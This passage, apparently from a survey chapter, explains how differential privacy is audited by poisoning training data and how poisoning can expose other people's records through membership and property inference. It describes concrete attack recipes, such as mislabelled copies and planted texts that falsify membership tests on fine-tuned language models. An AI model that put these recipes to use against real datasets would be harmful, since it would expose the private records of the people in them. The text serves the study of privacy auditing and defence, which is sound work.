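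For example, a learner could fit the earlier data, which has 100 records at x = 1 with half in each class, using logistic regression with λ = 100, output perturbation and a stated ε of 1. Without noise, the clean coefficient is 0, and relabelling one record from +1 to −1 lowers it to −0.008. With noise, the coefficient falls below −0.008 half the time for a poisoned model and 33.5% of the time for a clean one. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is 0.40, so the true ε is at least 0.40.

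### The steps of an audit

For most learners there is no formula for these probabilities, so the auditor estimates them by training many models. An audit has five steps:

1. **Poison:** choose one or more rows and alter them.
2. **Train** N models on the clean data and N on the poisoned data, with new privacy noise each time.
3. **Separate:** use these models to find a region S that poisoned models land in much more often than clean ones.
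4. **Test:** train N new models on each dataset, and count how many land in S. Call the counts n₁ for the poisoned data and n₀ for the clean data.
5. **Bound:** compute a lower confidence limit for log(p₁/p₀) and divide it by k.

The fourth step needs new models because a region that separates one batch of models well does so partly by chance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits of a learner whose true privacy level they knew. When they used the same outputs to choose the threshold and compute the bound, a "95%" lower bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits. The error rate rose with more data, in one setting from 1.8% with 100 outputs per dataset to 19.4% with 10,000. They found the mistake of reusing outputs in several published audits.

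Sometimes the models outside S give a higher bound on ε than those inside it. For example, if 80% of poisoned models and 40% of clean ones land in S, the ratio inside S is 2. The ratio outside S is 3, because 60% of clean models and only 20% of poisoned ones land there.

For the last step, Lu and colleagues, the auditing team whose influence-based test point came up earlier, use an approximate confidence interval for the ratio of two proportions. Its lower end is

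log(n₁/n₀) − 1.96 √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀ − 2/N).

Suppose the auditor in the example trains 10,000 new models on each dataset, and 5,000 poisoned and 3,352 clean ones land in S. The bound is 0.400 − 0.034 = 0.37. The more common Clopper–Pearson method bounds the two probabilities separately, then takes the log of their ratio, which gives 0.35. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the first method had about the intended error rate, while the second was much more conservative than necessary.

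### Copies of the poison point

An auditor can make the poisoned models easier to recognise by altering k rows in the same way, but must then divide the result by k. The table shows what 10,000 test runs per dataset would typically give in the example. The last row uses the most favourable counts the formula allows.

| Stated ε | Altered rows | Poisoned models in S | Clean models in S | Lower bound on ε |
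|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 | 4,804 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 5,000 | 3,631 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 3,352 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 8 | 5,000 | 204 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1 | 5,000 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.91 |

When ε is small, altering one row barely changes the counts, and sampling error hides most of the difference. At a stated ε of 0.1, altering eight rows instead of one triples the bound. Altering one row makes the models easy to tell apart when ε is large, so using eight rows and dividing the result by eight loses most of the evidence. Lu and colleagues used eight copies of the altered row up to ε = 2, two up to ε = 8, and one above that.

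The last row also shows the limit on the bound this method can give. The evidence is strongest when all N poisoned models and only one clean model land in S, which gives a bound of about log N − 1.96. With 10,000 runs this is 7.25, so an audit of this size cannot tell a learner with a true ε of 8 from one with no privacy at all. Raising the limit to 16 would take about 63 million runs per dataset. The Clopper–Pearson method, which can also handle a count of zero, has a slightly higher limit of 7.9 with 10,000 runs.

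### A point along the direction of least variance

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) applied this approach to DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise during training. DP-SGD can train logistic regression as well as neural networks.

The limit on gradients weakens ordinary poisoning, which relies on points with very large gradients. Jagielski and colleagues first tried a standard backdoor, a white square in the corner of images with changed labels. On pictures of clothing, this attack never established an ε above 0.11, even when they added no noise, which left the learner with no privacy guarantee.

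Jagielski and colleagues then looked for a direction in which even a short gradient would stand out. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, so the clean gradients vary little in any direction in which the features vary little. The attack uses the singular value decomposition of X to find the direction of least variation. It places a poison point along that direction, at a length typical of the data, and gives it the label to which a clean model assigns the lowest probability. To tell the models apart, they compared the prediction at the poison point with the prediction for an input of all zeros.

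The audits covered logistic regression and small neural networks, trained on clothing images, photographs of vehicles and shopping records. Each audit used 500 models per dataset to choose a threshold and another 500 to compute a lower bound on ε. At 99% confidence, the highest bound an audit could give was 4.54. For every dataset and kind of model, the new attack gave a bound 2.5 to 1,500 times as high as membership inference, which tries to recognise training records without poisoning. For a neural network trained on shopping records with a stated ε of 4, the new attack gave a bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for membership inference.

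Most of the bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the stated ε. Earlier proofs had lowered the stated ε of DP-SGD more than a thousandfold, but Jagielski and colleagues conclude that better proofs cannot lower it nearly as much again.

They also analysed ridge regression with Gaussian noise added to the coefficients. Suppose the two datasets share an extra record of length 1 in the direction of least variation, with a response of ½ in one and −½ in the other. Let S now be the sum of the clean records' squared components in that direction. By the update formula, the two fits differ by 1/(1 + λ + S). With the guarantee in its (ε, δ) form, this shift establishes a lower bound of about

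ελ / [2(1 + λ + S) √(π log(1.25/δ))].

The published formula is twice as large as the correct bound because its last step loses a factor of 2. With δ = 0.00001, λ = 10 and S = 1, the correct bound is about 1/15 of the stated ε. With S = 1,000, it is about 1/1,200, because the clean data limit how far poisoning can move the coefficients. When S is small, much of the remaining gap comes from the Gaussian noise. The privacy loss reaches the stated ε only for rare outputs, but the proof counts every output on one side of the midpoint between the two fits.

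### The whole coefficient vector as evidence

Lu and colleagues changed both the poison point and the evidence used to tell the models apart. For logistic regression, they chose the point with the longest influence vector, which estimates how the point shifts the coefficients. They then compared all the coefficients, because a prediction at a single input reflects only one combination of them.

To find the region S, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 coefficient vectors, half from each dataset. The classifier estimates the probability q that a vector came from the poisoned data. Because the two groups are equal in size, q/(1 − q) estimates how many times more likely the vector is with poisoning than without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best region consists of all vectors whose ratio exceeds some threshold. No other region with the same share of the clean models contains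 more of the poisoned ones. They tried every threshold, kept the one with the highest bound, and tested it on 10,000 new models per dataset.

The audits covered output and objective perturbation on six public datasets, including ones on breast tumours, banknotes and iris flowers. Each dataset was limited to two classes and at most 1,000 records, and the stated ε ranged from 0.1 to 50. Each audit trained 40,000 models and took 10 to 40 minutes.

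At some combinations of ε and the penalty λ, the noise left the learner with useless coefficients, which reveal almost nothing about the data. Lu and colleagues therefore chose penalties that kept the models usable. In the summed form, they used λ = 100 for output perturbation and λ = 1 for objective perturbation, lowering the latter to 0.1 for ε between about 1 and 8. A different penalty could give a different bound.

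The influence-based point consistently beat the least-variance point, often by a wide margin. It also beat a simple baseline that replaced a random record's features with those of a record from the other class. In some cases, the bound was within a factor of two of the stated ε. Lu and colleagues also upgraded the least-variance audit one step at a time and found that the better point and the richer evidence each raised the bound.

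### How the shape of the data matters

The least-variance point works well only if the data vary much less in some directions than in others. Lu and colleagues measured this unevenness by the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of X, and found that the least-variance point had more influence when the ratio was higher. The influence-based point always had more influence than the least-variance point, and the size of this advantage matched the improvement in the audits.

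Under output perturbation, even the simple baseline did about as well as the influence-based point on the iris and tumour data, which have very uneven variation and nearly separable classes. Both came close to the most leakage the audit could detect.

Lu and colleagues also tried an alternative based on the target-seeking attack of Ma and colleagues. They chose a target vector perpendicular to the clean coefficients, reasoning that it should be easy to distinguish from them. This attack performed nearly as well as the influence-based attack on some datasets but poorly on others.

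A likely reason is that the perpendicular target is set without regard to how strongly the data constrain the coefficients in each direction. In the earlier ridge regression with two correlated features and λ = 10, a point with a given residual moves the coefficients 2.4 times as far along (1, −1) as along (1, 1). The attack therefore does well when the clean coefficients point along (1, 1), because the perpendicular target is then along (1, −1). If the clean coefficients point along (1, −1) instead, the target is along (1, 1) and a point with the same residual produces a much shorter shift. Output perturbation adds equal noise in all directions, so a shorter shift is harder to detect. An attack that maximises the length of the shift moves the coefficients along (1, −1) in both cases.

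This advantage should be smaller under objective perturbation, where the noise also moves the coefficients furthest in the directions that the data constrain least. A large shift in one of these directions is no easier to detect if the noise there is just as large. Detection depends more on how much the altered row changes the gradient, which the influence-based search does not maximise directly.

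### Errors in released software

Lu and colleagues found two privacy failures, neither in a linear model. One was in Diffprivlib, IBM's open-source library for differential privacy. Its version of Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, released noisy counts of the records in each class but forced them to add up to the exact size of the dataset. Anyone could therefore use the total to distinguish with certainty between two datasets that differed by one added record, and the audit gave the highest detectable result at every stated ε.

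The other failure came from mismatched definitions of neighbouring datasets. The random forest used a definition in which neighbours differ by one added or deleted row. Replacing a row counts as a deletion and an addition, so a user who expects ε-level protection against replacement gets only 2ε. The audit's bound exceeded the stated ε until Lu and colleagues reconciled the two definitions.

Later work did find errors in linear models. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They checked the programs' internal steps rather than comparing the final outputs of thousands of runs. They ran a learner on one dataset and recorded the result of every step that adds noise, then ran it on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded results at those steps. In a correct program, the inputs to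 the noise steps differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, and everything else stays the same.

Three of the errors affected regression:

- **Diffprivlib's linear regression** set the noise for a squared feature from the feature's lower limit alone. For a feature between 0 and 10, the square can change by 100, but the program would assume a change of 0.
- **Diffprivlib's logistic regression** read the list of classes from the data. If only one record belongs to a class, the model reveals whether that record is present.
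- **SmartNoise**, another library, capped extreme values before a covariance calculation that its logistic regression uses, but then ran the calculation on the uncapped data. A single outlier could therefore have an unlimited effect.

Cebere and colleagues reported the errors to the libraries' maintainers. A poisoning audit could easily miss the second error, because a typical test has two classes with many records in each, so altering one row never removes a class. Inspecting the program can also miss errors, because it checks only the datasets and the parts of the code that the auditor tries.

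### What a low result means

A bound far below the stated ε can have several causes, and the one-feature example shows how large each can be. For output perturbation with one feature, altering a row leaks exactly λεΔ/2, where Δ is how far the change moves the noise-free coefficient. The table shows the effect of relabelling one record when the stated ε is 1.

| Penalty λ | Shift Δ | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
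| 1 | 0.038 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

Leakage can be low because of the particular dataset. The sensitivity bound ignores the clean records, which, like the penalty, limit how far one record can move the coefficient. So when the penalty is weak, the noise is much larger than this dataset requires, and the leakage is far below the promised limit. Leakage would be higher with less favourable data. If the other 99 records all had x = 0, relabelling the remaining one would leak 0.49 at λ = 10, not 0.14.

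The theoretical guarantee can also be loose. With one feature, the sensitivity bound is nearly twice as large as necessary, so no attack on any dataset can make this learner leak more than ε = 0.53, although its stated ε is 1.

The attack may be weak. With λ = 100, moving a record from x = 1 to x = 0.5 without relabelling it gives a leakage of only 0.10, a quarter of the leakage from relabelling. Sampling error also lowers the bound slightly, for example from 0.40 to 0.37.

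For output perturbation, an auditor can separate these causes by refitting the model without noise and measuring Δ. This takes two fits instead of 40,000 but tests only the theory, while the repeated runs also test whether the software adds the noise it should. Other learners have no such formula, and an auditor usually cannot tell which cause produced a low result.

Randomness that isn't used in the privacy proof can also lower the measured bound. Jagielski and colleagues audited a neural network with a stated ε of 4 and got a bound of 0.89 when every run started from the same weights. When the starting weights varied widely, the bound fell to 0.02, although the accuracy and the proven guarantee stayed the same.

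*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proposes designing algorithms with audited privacy as an explicit measure, in the hope that proofs greatly overstate the true ε. An algorithm could then look private only because nobody has found the right attack. Audits of logistic regression improved greatly between 2020 and 2022 because the attacks got better, not because the learners leaked more. Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to attempts to break a code, which can inform the code's design but never prove it secure.

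### How tight recent audits are

Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several published audits and recomputed their bounds with valid statistics. One of these audits, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, tested logistic regression trained with DP-SGD on features extracted from 25,000 photographs. The auditor chose starting coefficients that would make the test record easy to detect and trained 500 models on each dataset. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions.

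| Stated ε | Bound with threshold chosen on the same runs | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

The valid bounds rise from 16% of the stated ε to 81%. An auditor would probably do slightly worse, because the last column uses the best valid method for each row, and an auditor has to choose the method in advance. The figures also may not apply to an ordinary training run, because the starting coefficients were favourable.

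With 500 runs per dataset, simple counting could not establish an ε above 4.9. The audit avoids this limit by assuming that the learner's privacy follows the pattern of Gaussian noise. The auditor estimates how far apart two bell curves must be to produce the observed error rates, then calculates the ε for that distance. The assumption suits DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise, but not the logistic regression method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which uses a different kind of noise.

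An audit can use more of its models to compute the privacy bound and still be statistically valid. The 2020 audit by Jagielski and colleagues set aside half the models to choose the threshold. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit on clothing images but split the models into five groups. They chose a threshold on each group in turn, computed a bound from the other four, and reported the highest of the five bounds at a stricter confidence level. This raised the bounds by 16% to 40%.

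For penalised linear models, some recent work calculates the leakage instead of measuring it. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the exact trade-off between the two kinds of error for penalised linear regression with Gaussian noise in the coefficients. It finds that, for some datasets, someone who sees only the model's output for one well-chosen input can learn as much as they would from the coefficients, although realistic data may leak less. *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (2026) calculates average leakage for LASSO, which the standard sensitivity proof does not cover. Objective perturbation can leak less than output perturbation if replacing one record doesn't change which features LASSO selects. Under objective perturbation, more noise does not always improve privacy.

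### Auditing with a single training run

Training thousands of large neural networks is impractical. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced an audit that trains only one model. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, and may skip the uncertain ones.

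If the learner is ε-private, each guess is right with probability at most exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), which is 73% for ε = 1. Too many correct guesses show that the true ε is larger than stated. If an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 700 are right, the true ε is at least 0.73 with 95% confidence. Even if all 1,000 were right, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 5.8, at the same confidence.

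One-run audits are less tight than the best audits with many runs. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed two one-run audits of an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries and an auditor who could observe every training step. For stated ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the tighter audit gave valid bounds of 0.47, 1.06, 2.13 and 4.39, about half the stated values. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that an audit with many runs approaches the true ε if the auditor picks the right pair of datasets. For some algorithms, one-run audits seem to fall short of the true ε however many canaries they use.

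Part of the problem is that canaries interfere with one another, since they all affect the same model. Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, reduced the interference by using artificial canaries that are nearly unrelated to each other and judging each one separately instead of ranking them all. They report matching the best audits that use thousands of runs, even though their auditor has access only to the model's outputs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no guesses with a Gaussian model of the canaries' scores, which preserves more of their information. This Gaussian model describes the canaries' signals summed over the whole training run. In experiments, it clearly outperformed an earlier method that also used a Gaussian approximation.

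Auditors can also search for better canaries, much as attackers search for poison points. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) improves them with gradients computed through the training process. The optimised canaries gave higher bounds than random or mislabelled images when ε was large. At ε = 1 the gains were inconsistent, probably because the noise hid most of the signal.

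One-run audits are poorly suited to small linear models. Canaries interfere least when they point in perpendicular directions, and a model with ten features allows only ten such canaries. Even if the auditor guessed all ten correctly, the lower bound on ε would be only 1.05. Small linear models also train quickly, so an auditor can do the thousands of runs that a tighter audit needs.

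## Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker can add points to the training data to learn about other people's records, whereas a privacy audit measures how much a model reveals about rows that the auditor controls. The attack is possible when several parties, such as hospitals, pool their data to train a model, because each party chooses what it contributes and can use the finished model. The attacker may want to know whether a particular person's record is in the training data (membership inference) or what share of the records has some property (property inference).

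### What a model reveals without poisoning

Even an unpoisoned model reveals something about which records it was trained on, because it usually fits those records better than new ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, tested an attack in which the attacker classifies a record as a training record if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss.

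They trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and neural networks for comparison, to sort photographs and shopping histories into 100 classes. Each training set had 10,000 records. The attacker then had to distinguish these records from 10,000 others mixed in with them, so random guesses would be right half the time.

| Data | Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members found | Share of "member" calls that were right |
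|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Logistic regression | 22.5% | 15.5% | 5,179 | 56% |
| Photographs | Neural network | 100% | 16.8% | 7,716 | 94% |
| Purchases | Logistic regression | 94.2% | 69.5% | 6,008 | 62% |
| Purchases | Neural network | 98.2% | 60.5% | 9,461 | 64% |

The attacker's advantage is the share of members they correctly label as members minus the share of non-members they wrongly label as members. For logistic regression, it was about 11 percentage points on the photographs and 23 on the purchases. Jayaraman and Evans used a weak penalty because it minimised test error. They average the losses, so their value of 0.00001 corresponds to λ = 0.1.

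A stronger penalty should reduce the leakage. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) proves that for convex models the leakage falls to zero as the penalty grows without limit. The paper measures leakage by mutual information, which is how much an attacker can learn from the coefficients, on average, about whether a record was in the training data. When λ is very large compared with n, the coefficients approach the vector that minimises the penalty alone. That vector is the same for every dataset, so an attacker can't use it to learn which records were in the training data.

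Farokhi and Kaafar conclude that regularisation reduces leakage, but the theorem covers only the limit and doesn't show that every increase in λ helps. In their experiments with linear regression on census data, the attacker's advantage fell as the penalty grew, but the training sets had only ten records with five features each. The result also doesn't apply to a learner that adds less noise when the penalty is stronger. In the earlier output perturbation example, raising λ increased the leakage.

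### Why mislabelled copies expose a record

A record that a logistic regression already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no effect on the coefficients, so the model is nearly the same with or without it. An attacker who knows the record's features can change this by adding copies with the wrong label. The copies make the model less confident in the true class, so the true record, if present, has a larger effect on the coefficients.

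Adding the record raises the model's score at its features x by roughly

**(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x,**

where p is the probability that the model without the record gives to the record's true class, and H is the Hessian with the record and all poison points included. Mislabelled copies increase the first factor. They also add curvature, which reduces the second, so more copies are not always better.

For example, suppose the target record has features (1, 1) and label +1. All other clean records have a second feature of 0, and there are so many of them that they hold the first coefficient at 4. Only the target and its r mislabelled copies affect the second coefficient, b. The optimality condition for b is

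z/(1 + eᵗ) − r/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) = λb, with t = 4 + b,

where z is 1 if the target is in the data and 0 if it is not. The table gives the score t for λ = 0.1.

| Mislabelled copies | Score without the record | Score with the record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 4 | −1.78 | −0.86 | 0.92 |

The attacker does not know the other records exactly, and chance differences among them also change the score. If those differences typically change it by 0.3, the attacker cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.15 but can detect one of 0.98. With one mislabelled copy of the record, the model gives the true class a probability of 43% if the record is absent and 67% if it is present.

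Correctly labelled copies have the opposite effect. Eight of them would shrink the difference from 0.15 to 0.05, because the model would then fit the record well whether or not it was in the data. A stronger penalty also protects the record. With λ = 1, no number of mislabelled copies produces a difference above about 0.15.

### Membership attacks on linear models and neural networks

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) used mislabelled copies in this way, mainly against neural networks. They picked 250 photographs at random from a standard set of 50,000 and, for each one, added as many as 16 copies, all with the same wrong label. The attacker compared the model's loss on each photograph with the losses of 128 substitute models, half of which had been trained on it.

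This attack found 7% of the members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies per photograph, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. Poisoning helped most with ordinary records. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect, four copies raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%. The attack was much less effective when the copies of a photograph had different wrong labels. All 250 attacks ran at once and together lowered the model's test accuracy from 92% to 88%.

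Tramèr and colleagues prove that poisoning can reveal whether a record was used to train a linear support vector machine. When the classes are separable, the model depends only on the support vectors, the records closest to its boundary. Removing any other record leaves the model unchanged, so membership inference on that record is impossible. For some of these records, an attacker can turn the record into a support vector by placing one poison point of the opposite class very close to it. The boundary must then pass between the two points if the record is present, and it lies farther from the poison point if the record is absent. By measuring that distance, the attacker can determine with certainty whether the record was in the training data.

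The proof assumes that the attacker knows every other training record. It applies only to records that could be the closest of their class to some straight boundary, but in high dimensions almost all records meet this condition. In a small experiment on clothing images, 200 mislabelled points raised the number of clean records serving as support vectors from 121 to 512, out of 2,000. Anyone who can read a support vector machine's stored parameters can recover these records directly.

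An attacker can also target a whole class. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, using deep image classifiers rather than linear models. They took photographs of aeroplanes from outside the victim's data, gave them random wrong labels, and added 1,000 of them to 10,000 clean images. For the aeroplanes in the training data, the AUC of a membership test rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member.

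Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that leaves every label correct. It works when the victim uses a ready-made network to extract features and trains only a new classifier on them. The attacker slightly changes a picture of another object until the network gives it nearly the same features as an aeroplane. The picture still looks normal, but the new classifier is in effect trained on a mislabelled aeroplane. If that classifier is a logistic regression, this amounts to the mislabelled-copy attack on a linear model.

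### Inferring a property of the whole dataset

For property inference, the attacker adds records that have the property and gives them all the same label. These additions change the model's predictions for records with the property more when fewer clean records have it.

Let θ be the poisoned share of the training data, s the share of clean records with the property, and q the share of those records in class 1. The attacker adds records with the property, all labelled 1. Among all records with the property, the share labelled 1 becomes

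**[θ + s(1 − θ)q] / [θ + s(1 − θ)].**

If the property is a 0-or-1 feature in an unpenalised logistic regression, the optimality condition makes the model's average predicted probability on training records with the property equal the share of them labelled 1. With θ = 10% and q = 37%, this average is 54% if s, the share of clean records with the property, is 30%, and 46% if s is 70%. Records with predicted probabilities near the average therefore change class depending on s, and the attacker can detect this from predicted labels alone.

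In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) proved that this attack works on any learner close to the best possible classifier, provided that enough records with the property have uncertain labels. They tested it on logistic regression and neural networks. One task was to predict income from census records, and the attacker wanted to learn the dataset's race or gender balance. The other was to detect spam in Enron emails, and the attacker wanted to learn how many emails had a negative tone, which was not a feature in the data.

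In each test, the attacker had to choose between two possible shares, such as 30% and 70%. With 9–10% poison, the attacker chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The attack even worked for a random feature unrelated to the task. An earlier attack without poisoning did barely better than chance on that feature, even though it had access to all of a network's weights.

Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022), in *SNAP*, need less poison because they use the model's predicted probabilities. Their attacker copies records that have the property and the more common label, then flips that label. If π is the share of records with the property that have the common label, the poison should raise the odds of the flipped label by

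θ / [(1 − θ)sπ].

The published formula has an extra term, apparently from a mistake about how often the poison repeats a given record. The term is small when the clean model gives the flipped label a low probability. With 0.4% poison and π = 90%, a flipped label's probability rises from 10% to 36% if the property's share is 1%, but only to 19% if the share is 3.5%. In a test with these two shares and this amount of poison, the attack identified the correct share 96% of the time.

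In *SNAP*, Chaudhari and colleagues attacked logistic regression on census data and inferred the share of women with 91% accuracy by poisoning 3% of the training data. The attack by Chase and colleagues reached 57% accuracy with the same amount of poison. *SNAP* also tests whether any record in the data has a given property, and needed at most eight poison points to do this with above 95% accuracy.

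### Poison that makes a membership test wrong

People also want to use membership tests as evidence, for instance in lawsuits over whether a company trained a language model on copyrighted books. Poisoning can make these tests give wrong results as well. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the texts in a dataset and fine-tuned language models on the result. They counted a text as a member if the training data contained the text itself or a close variant, such as one that shared a run of seven words. The replacements never changed which texts were members by this definition.

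The attack hid a member by replacing a close variant with another that left little trace of the target text in the model. It made a non-member look like a member by planting ten texts that fell just outside the definition of a member but affected the model in much the same way as the target. The best of five tests on a set of texts with personal information had an AUC of 0.65 on clean data and 0.09 after poisoning. An AUC below 0.5 means the test ranks members below non-members more often than not.

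Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that if the planted texts perfectly imitate the effect of real members and non-members, any advantage a test has on clean data becomes at least as large a disadvantage on poisoned data. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning, and the tests were weak even without poisoning.

The same ambiguity is exact in linear models, because the optimality condition depends only on the sum of the records' pulls. Different records with equal pulls therefore produce identical coefficients. In the earlier one-feature example, adding either (2, −6) or (4, −3.43) gives a coefficient of −0.143, so no one can tell from the coefficient alone which record was in the data.

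If someone else could have added to the training data, a positive test is therefore weak evidence that the model's owner used a particular record. An author could plant text online that makes an honest company appear to have copied a book. A negative test is also weak evidence that the record was absent. A court or auditor with access to the training data could avoid this problem by inspecting it directly.

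### What differential privacy covers

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. In membership inference, the attacker adds the same poison whether or not the target record is present, so the two possible datasets still differ in only one row. If the record is equally likely to be present or absent, the earlier limit on correct guesses (73% for ε = 1) therefore still applies, however many points the attacker adds. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues expect private training to prevent their attack.

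The guarantee is useful only if ε is small. When Jayaraman and Evans trained private logistic regression on the photographs, matching the ordinary model's accuracy required an ε of about 50, even with the tightest accounting method. At that level the bound on the attacker's success is practically 100%, although the attacks they tried did little better than chance.

Differential privacy gives only limited protection against poisoning that falsifies the result of a membership test. At ε = 0.1, ten changed rows can make a false result up to 2.7 times as likely. Noise that strong also prevents a test on unpoisoned data from detecting much.

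The differential privacy guarantee does not cover properties of a whole dataset, as Chase and colleagues point out. If 30% of the records in one dataset of 10,000 have a property and 50% do in another of the same size, the datasets differ in at least 2,000 rows. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee then allows some outcome to be exp(200) times as likely under one as under the other. The guarantee can still help when a property is rare. If only ten records have it, an attacker trying to detect whether the property is present at all can be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 0.1.
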